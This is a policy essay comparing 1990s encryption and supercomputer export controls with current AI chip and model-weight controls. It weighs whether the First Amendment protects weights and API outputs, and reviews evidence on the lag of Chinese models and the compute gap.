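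The government avoided a binding defeat by relaxing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on the blog Discourse.net. The sequence of events fits that explanation, but Congress and industry were also pressing officials to relax the rules.

### Junger

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department decided that four of the five programs he submitted were subject to export controls. It also told him he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled code. A district judge held that encryption source code is too functional and not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect it.

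The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that decision. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that a court should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may restrict it.

A programmer could lose at that second step. The judges said national security can outweigh free speech, but the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction would materially reduce it. They didn't say whether the encryption rules met this standard. The government had just changed the rules, so the judges sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new ones.

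Of the three cases, only Junger's produced a binding appellate ruling, and it binds only federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Zaaiman is therefore wrong that governments lost because code was considered speech. Hoefer also goes too far in saying these suits made clear that governments can control intangible code, since the courts never settled whether governments could require a license to publish it.

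A court can restrict the distribution of code even when the First Amendment applies to it. In a later case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, but it upheld an order forbidding the program's distribution because the order was aimed at what the program did.

### The exception for published information

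Export law usually exempts published information. When Bernstein sued the Commerce Department, its rules had exceptions for software that was publicly available, came from fundamental research or served educational purposes, and made allowances for software already available from foreign sources. The Ninth Circuit panel noted that encryption software got none of these exceptions. In her 1997 ruling, Patel held the regulations unconstitutional partly because they singled out encryption software in this way.

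Export controls normally exempt published material, and the AI Diffusion Rule likewise didn't restrict published weights. To make companies get a licence before publishing weights, officials would have to write a special exception, as they did for encryption. A company could then object, as Bernstein did, that the government was treating its publication worse than other people's.

*The open weight paradox*, an article on the website LessWrong, calls the longstanding protection of code as speech a genuine constitutional barrier to such restrictions. This claim has some merit for source code, but the barrier may not exist for model weights, because a court would first have to decide that weights are speech.

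### Are numbers that nobody reads speech?

No court appears to have answered this question by early December 2026.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that model weights generally aren't protected. Programmers write source code partly for each other, and anyone who knows a little Python can follow a short program that builds a small model. The weights of that model are a long list of numbers that mean nothing even to a skilled engineer. A computer uses them to produce answers, so they are closer to object code, on which the Ninth Circuit panel gave no opinion.

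He also thinks the Sixth Circuit's reasoning was too generous. The court protected source code as a way to exchange ideas about programming, but, as the legal scholar Orin Kerr pointed out, almost anything can convey ideas about itself. Selling padlocks isn't a form of speech, even though letting someone take a new padlock apart may be the best way to explain it.

The fact that nobody reads model weights can't be enough to deny them protection. Nobody reads the bits in a film or video game file either, and the government still can't ban films and games as it pleases. Rozenshtein accepts that banning a game could violate people's rights even if its object code isn't speech, and that restricting weights could likewise violate the rights of people who want to use a model. He answers that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That answer has weakened since 2024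 because, according to Vagle, open-weight models are surging in popularity. People who want to modify a model or keep their questions private often can't use someone else's server.

Another difference, however, is that a film file plays what its makers wanted people to see, while weights produce answers to questions that their developer never saw. One person may use the weights to write a poem, and another may use the same file to attack a network. This makes the weights look more like a machine than a message.

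Some lawyers argue that resembling speech is enough to protect a model. An article in Lawfare describes language models as models of expressive activity and concludes that they have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which would subject restrictions on them to the strictest test, though it acknowledges that this is contestable. I would be surprised if judges went that far, because they would have to give the same protection to a model that mostly writes and runs attack code.

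A more modest argument is that some people publish weights to communicate. A researcher might release a small model so that others can check a claim about how it works, much as Bernstein wanted other cryptographers to examine Snuffle. Rozenshtein considers comparing weights to scientific data, but replies that people mainly use weights to run a model. He is probably right about most releases by large companies. Research releases have a stronger claim to protection, and a rule requiring a licence for every release would cover them too.

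The judges in Bernstein's case disagreed about a similar problem. If people often use weights to communicate, a court might strike down a licensing rule for everyone, as Judge Fletcher did. If they rarely do, the court would probably follow Judge Nelson and decide each researcher's claim separately, leaving the rule in force for everyone else. Companies therefore benefit from showing that researchers study published weights, and the government benefits from exempting researchers before anyone sues.

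*Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the Commerce Department by the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. This is plausible, but under Junger the limit would depend on what the restriction achieved. If the government tried to stop an American company from publishing a model that finds software flaws, and an equally good Chinese model was already free to download, officials would struggle to show that the restriction materially reduced the harm. They would have a much better case if the American model were the first to give useful help with a biological weapon.

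Richey would have treated the two models the same way, because he refused to question the president's judgment about what was already available abroad. For many models, the outcome may therefore depend more on whether judges examine the evidence of harm than on whether they call the weights speech.

### Private transfers and API access

A company that sends its weights confidentially to one foreign customer has a weaker First Amendment claim than one that publishes them. It is selling a valuable secret, and it usually requires the customer to keep it secret, whereas Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle so that other people could discuss it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* points to aircraft certification and staged drug approval as templates for licensing AI. Those comparisons fit a private sale reasonably well but are less convincing for publication, because aircraft certification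 doesn't restrict publishing.

With API access, the weights stay secret but people read the model's answers. That makes it easier to argue that government controls on access restrict speech, though it is less obvious whose speech they restrict.

In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Bartholdi (2026) argues that AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to say. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. He also argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source.

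The first answer assumes that a model's replies express something its developer wanted to say. Lawfare's article on AI safety laws gives a good reason to doubt this. ChatGPT may tell you that Paul is the best Beatle even if you and everyone at OpenAI disagree, so it is hard to say which human is expressing that opinion. The article argues only that courts shouldn't treat every output as somebody's speech, not that the First Amendment never applies to AI.

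Bartholdi's second answer protects the reader, so it doesn't depend on whether a machine can have an opinion. But it is of limited use against an export control, because the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. A foreign customer in Nairobi therefore can't claim a right to read Fable 5's answers, though an American or a Canadian living in Ohio could. The June 2026 order covered the Canadian directly, while the American lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality. The government would say that this was the company's responsibility.

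A company can also argue that export controls restrict its own right to speak to a foreign audience. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit panel wrote that restricting exports burdened his right to speak, regardless of his foreign readers' rights. The opinion no longer has legal force, but the government had not contested that point.

In one respect, restricting API access is harder to defend than restricting encryption code. In the 1990s, officials could truthfully say they were concerned only with the code's ability to scramble messages, not the ideas it expressed. If officials restrict a chatbot because its answers teach people how to break into computers, they are concerned with what people will learn from reading those answers. A court could treat this as a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny.

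The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even advice about peaceful methods. But the June order covered every foreigner and every answer, not just named groups, so officials would have trouble showing that it restricted no more speech than necessary.

FIRE distinguishes between AI that gives people information and AI that does things for them, such as finding and buying a pair of shoes. The government can regulate actions more easily, as it did when it punished O'Brien for burning his draft card. FIRE warns that the same system can switch between the two within a single task, which makes it hard to write a rule that covers only one. The First Amendment may protect a model's explanation of a flaw in a program, but it is unlikely to protect the model's use of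 that flaw to enter someone's network.

### Is a private letter easier to challenge?

Within days of the June order, the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea called it a prior restraint in *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026). The newsletter complained that the public didn't know the specific threat or the law that officials had relied on. If a court agreed that the order restricted speech, it would probably ask about the same safeguards as in Bernstein's case.

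| Safeguard | Encryption rules of 1996 | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Clear grounds for refusing permission | National security or foreign policy | None made public |
| Short, fixed time limit | 90 days, but none after referral to the president | None made public |
| Prompt review by a judge | None of the decision itself | Very limited |
| Government must go to court first | No | No |

On this comparison, the letter is more open to legal challenge than the old rules, which exporters in 1996 could at least read. An unpublished letter to one company makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials acted because of the product or because they disliked the company. Courts require standards partly to prevent that kind of abuse. Anthropic could easily have shown that the letter harmed it, whereas Bernstein eventually failed to show that the rules still threatened him.

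But the government could answer that BIS mostly uses such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment, which nobody considers speech. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit panel distinguished rules aimed at expression from general laws, such as building permit requirements. A city could abuse its permit law to punish a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but courts wait for evidence of abuse before intervening. A judge might similarly uphold BIS's general power to send letters and consider only whether this one was lawful.

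The government can also end the dispute by withdrawing the letter. Bernstein's case lasted eight years, while officials eased the June order after two weeks. A company can ask for an emergency ruling within days, but it might reasonably prefer to negotiate with the officials who will decide on its next model.

### What export statutes leave for the courts

Normally a company can challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or ignore important evidence. Export law largely removes this option. In *Karn*, the statute barred courts from reviewing whether an item belonged on the Munitions List. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the Commerce Department had similar protection under the Export Administration Act. In one case, an exporter of laser mirrors couldn't get a court to review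 whether its mirrors were on the Commerce list.

By the time Karn's appeal was decided, the Commerce Department was relying on an emergency-powers law instead, so the D.C. Circuit told the lower court to reconsider whether he could bring his administrative-law claim. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves less room for such claims, because it exempts BIS's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. In *AI Export Controls*, a 2025 student article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Cremean expects courts to keep upholding these decisions.

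These limits don't prevent constitutional claims. Even the government accepted in *Karn* that the plaintiff could sue under the First Amendment. This gives AI companies a reason to present an ordinary complaint as a free-speech claim. A company that thinks officials misunderstood a jailbreak may be unable to challenge their factual findings in court, but it can argue that they restricted its speech.

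Courts may also hear a claim that an agency has exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Richey acknowledged that judges are more willing to review such claims, although he thought Karn was really disputing how officials had classified one disk. Anthropic could have argued that answering a question isn't an export under the 2018 Act. That seems more promising than the First Amendment argument, because a judge could accept it without deciding whether a machine's answers are speech. It would help little against a control on sending weights abroad, though, because sending a file is much more clearly an export.

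### Licensing without waiting for an answer

Vagle argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, even if nobody knows whether weights are speech. These protections would give the system a better chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech, and would give companies clearer rules and faster decisions even if courts decide otherwise.

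To meet the *Freedman* safeguards, such a system would need published standards, a short deadline and a quick hearing before a judge. The standards might name specific abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, rather than refer broadly to national security. Congress would also have to amend the 2018 Act to give judges a larger role.

Officials would dislike some aspects of deadlines and court review, since they may need weeks to test a model and may not want to reveal how they learned that a foreign group was trying to copy it. Judges can examine secret evidence in private, but they have little expertise in assessing whether a model is dangerous. A deadline could also lead officials to refuse a licence just because they haven't finished their tests. These are reasons to choose the deadline carefully, and perhaps to allow one extension with a judge's approval, but they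 don't justify an indefinite wait, which the encryption rules allowed once an application reached the president.

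## Have the AI controls slowed anyone down?

The chip controls have probably left Chinese companies with much less computing power than they would otherwise have, but they haven't left them with much worse models. In 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly four to eight months on most careful measurements. Nobody can say with confidence how long the lag would have been if Nvidia could have sold its chips to anyone.

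Nearly all the evidence is about chip controls. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in force too briefly to have a measurable effect on anyone's progress, but it did affect how foreign customers and governments think about American AI.

### What would count as working?

Supporters of the chip controls want them to reduce rivals' compute, weaken and delay rivals' models, and keep advanced AI out of rivals' weapons. A control can achieve one of these aims and fail at the next. A company with half the chips may find a way to train the same model, and a model that comes out eight months late won't delay an army that takes three years to adopt new technology.

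Judging whether the controls achieved each aim also requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model seven months after an American company released one just as good. Without the controls, the Chinese model might have come out at the same time as the American one, in which case the controls delayed it by seven months. Or the company might have been seven months behind anyway. It might even have been further behind without the controls, if the chip shortage they caused led its engineers to find more efficient methods.

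Epoch AI's estimates of the lag start in 2023, after the first chip rule of October 2022, so they can't show how the lag changed from before the controls. The controls also took time to have an effect. Nvidia sold the A800 to Chinese customers for about a year. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, says in *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) that DeepSeek's flagship models relied on chips from before the controls or on capacity rented abroad.

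A country can lag behind the United States in AI even when it can buy American chips freely. National Law Review, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, while no other country released more than eight. France's Mistral could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, but its flagship model still isn't at the frontier. China has far more engineers and money than France, so it would probably have done better with the same access to chips.

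The effect on military use is the hardest to assess. FDD claims that the controls slow Chinese work on autonomous weapons and target recognition, but does not measure the delay. A program that recognises ships in satellite photographs needs far less computing than a chatbot, and the Chinese government can give its armed forces priority for scarce chips. A shortage that hurts Chinese AI companies may therefore hardly affect the armed forces.

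### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most detailed public measurements come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026).

CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and estimates both from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. It then looks for an American model with the same ability as the Chinese one and counts the months between their releases. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August.

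On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model had a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance. A gap of eight months can therefore make a big difference to someone with a hard problem.

In DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched American ones that were only about two months old. The two results differ mostly because the two sides used different tests. On one set of school maths competition problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Easy tests can't separate good models, and developers can prepare for public ones, deliberately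 or not.

CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it may have some interest in finding an American lead. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more reliable than DeepSeek's.

The gap was shorter for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025, and that its ability in cyber tasks was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI, the British institute, estimated that the model was four to seven months behind in cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

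Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. With data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In May 2026 it put the average lag for open-weight models since January at four months. The two groups differ because some Chinese models are closed, but the best open models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure, from October, for cyber alone.

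| Source and date | What it measured | Lag behind the American or closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months, from the release dates |
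| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months, from the release dates |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest estimates of the lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the website LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It used whatever private tests its writers could find, so the factor is rough. Estimates also depend heavily on how researchers measure the lag. Epoch AI put it at four months, but the average score difference behind that figure was about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

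In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in a ranking by the evaluation company Arena. Stanford's AI Index had already reported in April that the gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead (quoted in Business Today, 2026).

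A week after Kimi K3 came out, British and American government testers published much less flattering results. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average in a test called The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software, the best models built attacks that could run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The results are preliminary and cover only cyber capabilities, so Moonshot may have caught up in web design while staying well behind in hacking.

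These measurements support a lag of several months, with no clear sign that it has grown since the controls began. They can't show that chips are the reason for it. If Chinese companies copy American models through distillation, for example, the lag partly measures how quickly they can collect those models' answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results fit the accusation. Those results could also mean that Moonshot hadn't trained the model much on hacking.

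### How large is the compute gap?

China is much further behind in computing power. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group, an American research firm that studies the Chinese economy, compared the total AI computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. It also projected the ratio under two American policies.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The American advantage peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and then falls. In the second, Washington strictly enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and revokes the licences for H200 sales. The advantage then doubles from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make itself.

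| American advantage in compute, 2030 | China struggles to make more chips | China makes many more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy, with renting through American providers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

These are projections, and Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two is more likely than either. The ratio also compares national totals. American firms divide their chips among several rival developers and hundreds of millions of customers, so a Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one model may face a smaller disadvantage than the national figures suggest.

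Even so, the controls make a difference in the projections. If China struggles to make chips, its companies have about 6 per cent of the American total in 2030 under strict enforcement and 20 per cent under the looser policy. If Chinese factories do well, the figures are 20 and 33 per cent. The controls have the most effect when China has no good substitute for American chips, just as the encryption controls of the 1990s had the most effect when buyers had no good substitute for American products.

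### How much gets through?

Chinese companies get American computing power in three main ways. Smugglers bring in chips, data centres in other countries rent them out, and since January 2026 Nvidia has been able to apply for licences to sell the H200 in China.

Rhodium Group's projection gives a rough idea of how much these three sources matter together. Its strict scenario shuts off all three, and the American advantage doubles. If the American total stayed the same, Chinese companies would have to lose half of their compute. The projected advantages for 2027, 12 times in the strict scenario and seven in the other, imply a loss of about two-fifths. On either estimate, a large part of the compute available to Chinese companies would come from sources that American officials have tried to close or could close.

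The total is easier to estimate than its parts. Smuggling is especially hard to estimate because smuggled sales go unreported. Chatham House says that smuggling is reportedly widespread and that traders have allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore to get chips to China.

FDD argues that smuggled chips are poorly suited to training large models. They arrive in small, irregular batches, often at a large markup and without warranties or updates, whereas a training run needs many matching chips for weeks. The largest known Chinese runs would take about 5,000 H100s nearly four months. Since manufacturers usually put eight chips in a server, a smuggler would have to deliver about 625 matching servers.

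This is a good argument about training, but smuggled chips are useful for answering customers' questions. Eight chips by themselves can run many models. A company can serve customers on its odd batches of smuggled chips and save its better, legally bought ones for training.

Renting avoids most of these problems, because the customer gets a complete data centre with working connections and technical support. It is also harder to stop, because for years BIS had treated renting computing power as outside its rules. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, which names foreign buyers who need a licence. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that officials had stalled Megaspeed's listing for months. If those reports are right,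 some of the leakage happened because officials chose to delay using powers they already had.

The new rule on rented chips gives existing operators until February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to see its effect. It also still allows smaller training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A Chinese company can still rent about 750 chips abroad, which could do that many operations in about seven months, running at 40 per cent of their top speed.

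Licensed sales depend on the Chinese government as well as the US government. According to National Law Review, the January rule on the H200 capped sales to China at a level tied to American shipments and required cloud companies that bought the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chips. So the number of H200s that the US is willing to license may be a poor guide to how many reach Chinese data centres.

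In April 2025, BIS required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The government reversed its position three months later. The charge measures Nvidia's loss rather than how much computing China was denied.

### What did foreign customers do?

Chinese open-weight models have become popular with developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to whichever model they choose, the Chinese share rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. National Law Review reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and that about 40 per cent of new modified models on the sharing site Hugging Face are based on them.

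OpenRouter's figures overstate Chinese companies' share of all AI use. Its customers are developers who like to switch between models, and the figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy access from an American provider. They also count tokens, so a developer who runs a cheap model ten times as often makes it look ten times as popular.

The rise began long before June 2026, so the order to Anthropic can't have caused it. Price is a more likely reason. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests than the American model closest to it in ability and price. The chip controls may have contributed indirectly, by giving Chinese companies a reason to make models that need less computing power. But releasing an open model is also a good way for a less famous company to win customers, whatever chips it has.

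The June order gave sellers of other models something to advertise, and Z.ai and Sakana used it, just as the German firm Utimaco had used Washington's key escrow plans in the 1990s. Z.ai may have been a little slower than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest, because CAISI dates the open-weight release of GLM-5.2 to 16 June, four days after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open models so that they could "control their fate".

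Other governments had started looking for alternatives before the order. Singapore's main national model, SEA-LION, moved to a Qwen base, and the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system in 2025 that turned out to be DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. Malaysia withdrew the announcement within a day, under American pressure.

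These projects make governments less dependent on the United States without making them independent. Sharma points out that a ministry using Qwen still needs Alibaba to release the next version. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national model programme because Naver had used components trained by someone else. Demand for national AI also increases the use of American models, which are the basis for more than a third of the government projects that build on open models.

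So far, most of these governments could switch suppliers at fairly low cost. Sharma notes that Southeast Asian developers deliberately use both American and Chinese base models, and that a ministry able to retrain on an American model next quarter isn't really tied to China. If the modified models, software and trained staff keep accumulating around one supplier, switching will become more expensive. The damage to American companies from the June order may then be much larger in five years than any sales they lost in 19 days.

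### Does denial make China more self-reliant?

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the chip controls have backfired. They write that after three years of tighter restrictions, the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. They think the controls may have caused this by forcing China to build cheaper AI on its own technology and then give it away.

FDD replies that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a goal of its 2015 industrial plan, several years before the main American controls. FDD adds that China still can't make enough of the best memory chips or chip-printing machines, and that Chinese technology company founders say the controls, rather than a lack of money or engineers, are the main thing slowing their work.

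China's chip programme began before the controls, but that doesn't show whether the controls sped it up. A government can want its own chips for years and pursue them seriously only when it can't buy foreign ones. Chinese AI companies also had little reason to use inferior Huawei chips while they could buy Nvidia's.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's own evidence has a similar problem. The gap narrowed after the controls began, but researchers also published better methods, Chinese companies hired more people, and some of those companies may have copied American models. Any of these could have narrowed the gap even without the controls.

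Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 is also a problem for Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument, because it suggests that selling more chips won't persuade China to give up making its own. FDD predicted in 2025 that Beijing would treat any access to American chips as temporary. Graylin and Rosenwasser could answer that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers, and won't change its mind because Washington grants a few licences. If so, lifting the controls now would do little to undo the harm.

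Rhodium Group's table shows how much this disagreement matters. If China's chip production grows at the same rate whatever the US policy, strict enforcement always leaves the United States further ahead. If strict enforcement instead causes Chinese chip production to succeed where it would have struggled under a looser policy, the United States has five times as much compute as China in 2030 under either policy, but strict enforcement also loses it chip sales to China.

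FDD also argues that smuggling proves the controls work, because nobody would pay smugglers for chips they could easily buy. There is some truth in this, but the controls would also be working if no chips got through, so FDD's reasoning would count any amount of smuggling as success. Smugglers' prices would be better evidence. If Chinese buyers pay twice the normal price, the controls have made chips scarce, but if the markup is 5 per cent, the controls are a minor inconvenience. FDD says markups are often large but gives no figures.

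Other evidence could help to separate the two views:

- **Chinese chip orders.** If Chinese companies ordered fewer domestic chips after Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025, and more when it had been restricted, American policy affects how fast China becomes self-reliant. If orders barely changed, FDD is probably right that Beijing's own policy matters more.
- **Training runs after February 2027.** Once the rule on rented chips fully applies, Chinese companies that relied on renting should train smaller models or release them later. If they carry on as before, they have found enough chips elsewhere or don't need them.
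- **The working quality of Chinese chips.** Factories can report impressive output while many of the chips fail or sit unused. What matters is whether developers train their best models on them.

On the present evidence, FDD has the better argument about compute. Chinese companies would have little reason to rent data centres in Malaysia or buy from smugglers if they had enough good chips at home. Graylin and Rosenwasser are right that the shortage of chips hasn't produced a large gap between American and Chinese models, but they haven't shown that the controls are the reason the gap is small.

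### Small gap in models, large gap in compute

A country with a fraction of the computing power can stay within months of the leader. Epoch AI's data includes an extreme example. Grok 4, released by the American company xAI in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scored 147 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5, released by Moonshot six and a half months later, scored 148 with about an eighty-sixth of the computing.

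The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips unusually inefficiently. But Kimi K2.5 also took about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5 and scored only slightly lower. Because Moonshot came second, it could read published research and see which approaches had worked. The figures also leave out failed experiments and the computing American companies spent on any answers Moonshot learned from. A follower can stay close behind with few chips, but overtaking the leader is harder because nobody has yet done the exploratory work, which takes a lot of computing.

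Encryption had no equivalent of the compute gap. Once a bank in Frankfurt had a good 128-bit program, it could protect every message it sent, using the computers it already owned. An American bank with ten times as many computers didn't get stronger encryption. The controls could therefore affect whether people abroad had strong encryption, but not how useful it was once they had it.

Cody, who thinks that controls on models can't hold, accepts that limits on chipmaking machines have slowed China's access to advanced computing. A ranking of the best models leaves out how many copies each side can run. An AI company needs chips every time someone uses its model. If an American and a Chinese company had equally good models that needed the same hardware, but the American company had seven times as many chips, it could serve seven times as many customers or run seven times as many copies to look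 for software flaws.

How much those extra copies are worth depends on what they do. If they mostly answer emails, the United States gets more revenue. Rhodium Group describes a disagreement over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. Anthropic and supporters of strict controls think the country with the most compute could soon use it to pull decisively ahead, while Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang and others expect ordinary, gradual progress. If Anthropic is right, the current gap of a few months could grow much larger even if no more chips are smuggled or sold.

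## Are the controls on supercomputers and hacking tools a better precedent?

The American limits on exporting fast computers are a closer precedent for the AI chip controls than the encryption controls are. The closest precedent for controlling models that can break into networks is a set of controls on hacking tools that 41 governments agreed to in 2013. Encryption software is still the best match for published model weights.

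### A speed limit for computers

Fast computers can simulate nuclear explosions, which lets a country that has already tested nuclear weapons improve them with fewer tests. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, write that before the 1990s there were only a few supercomputers in the world, and American companies made almost all of them. From 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, coordinated their sales to other countries.

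American officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated with a formula rather than by timing the machine on a real problem. In 1992 an exporter needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports, much as the AI Diffusion Rule later sorted them into three groups. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence, and countries such as Iran could buy almost none. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers needed one above 2,000.

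| Date of rule (to 1996) or announcement (from 1999) | Limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in the six years after January 1996, doubling about every 15 months. Officials could hardly have kept the old limit, because by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS and many office PCs would have needed a licence.

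Officials based the limit mostly on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 the industry expected a 26,000 MTOPS computer to be widely available within months, so they set the new limit at 28,000. The law also required the president to tell Congress about every military use of computers up to the new speed. GAO counted 172 known uses and found that the president's report covered only 22. Six years later, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) made similar complaints.

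Congress made the limits harder to change. A defence law for fiscal year 1998 required exporters to give notice of many sales. To raise the computer speed that triggered a notice, the president had to justify the increase and then wait six months. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls, but he kept them because the law required it. His administration had avoided this problem for encryption by relaxing the rules before Congress passed a statute.

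### Twenty ordinary processors

The limits applied to individual machines, but people could link several slower computers into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. If you simply add up the speeds, eight such processors matched the limit of 28,000, and twenty reached 70,000.

That December, GAO reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and it called the controls "ineffective". Its report included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a country in the third tier.

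A cluster is less useful than a single computer of the same theoretical speed. Suppose 5 per cent of a calculation has to run in sequence and 20 computers share the rest. The job takes 5 + 95/20 = 9.75 per cent of the time one of those computers would need, so it runs about ten times as fast rather than 20 times. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were also harder to operate than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

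MTOPS was a poor measure even of single machines. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. The Commerce Department replaced the formula on 24 April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006).

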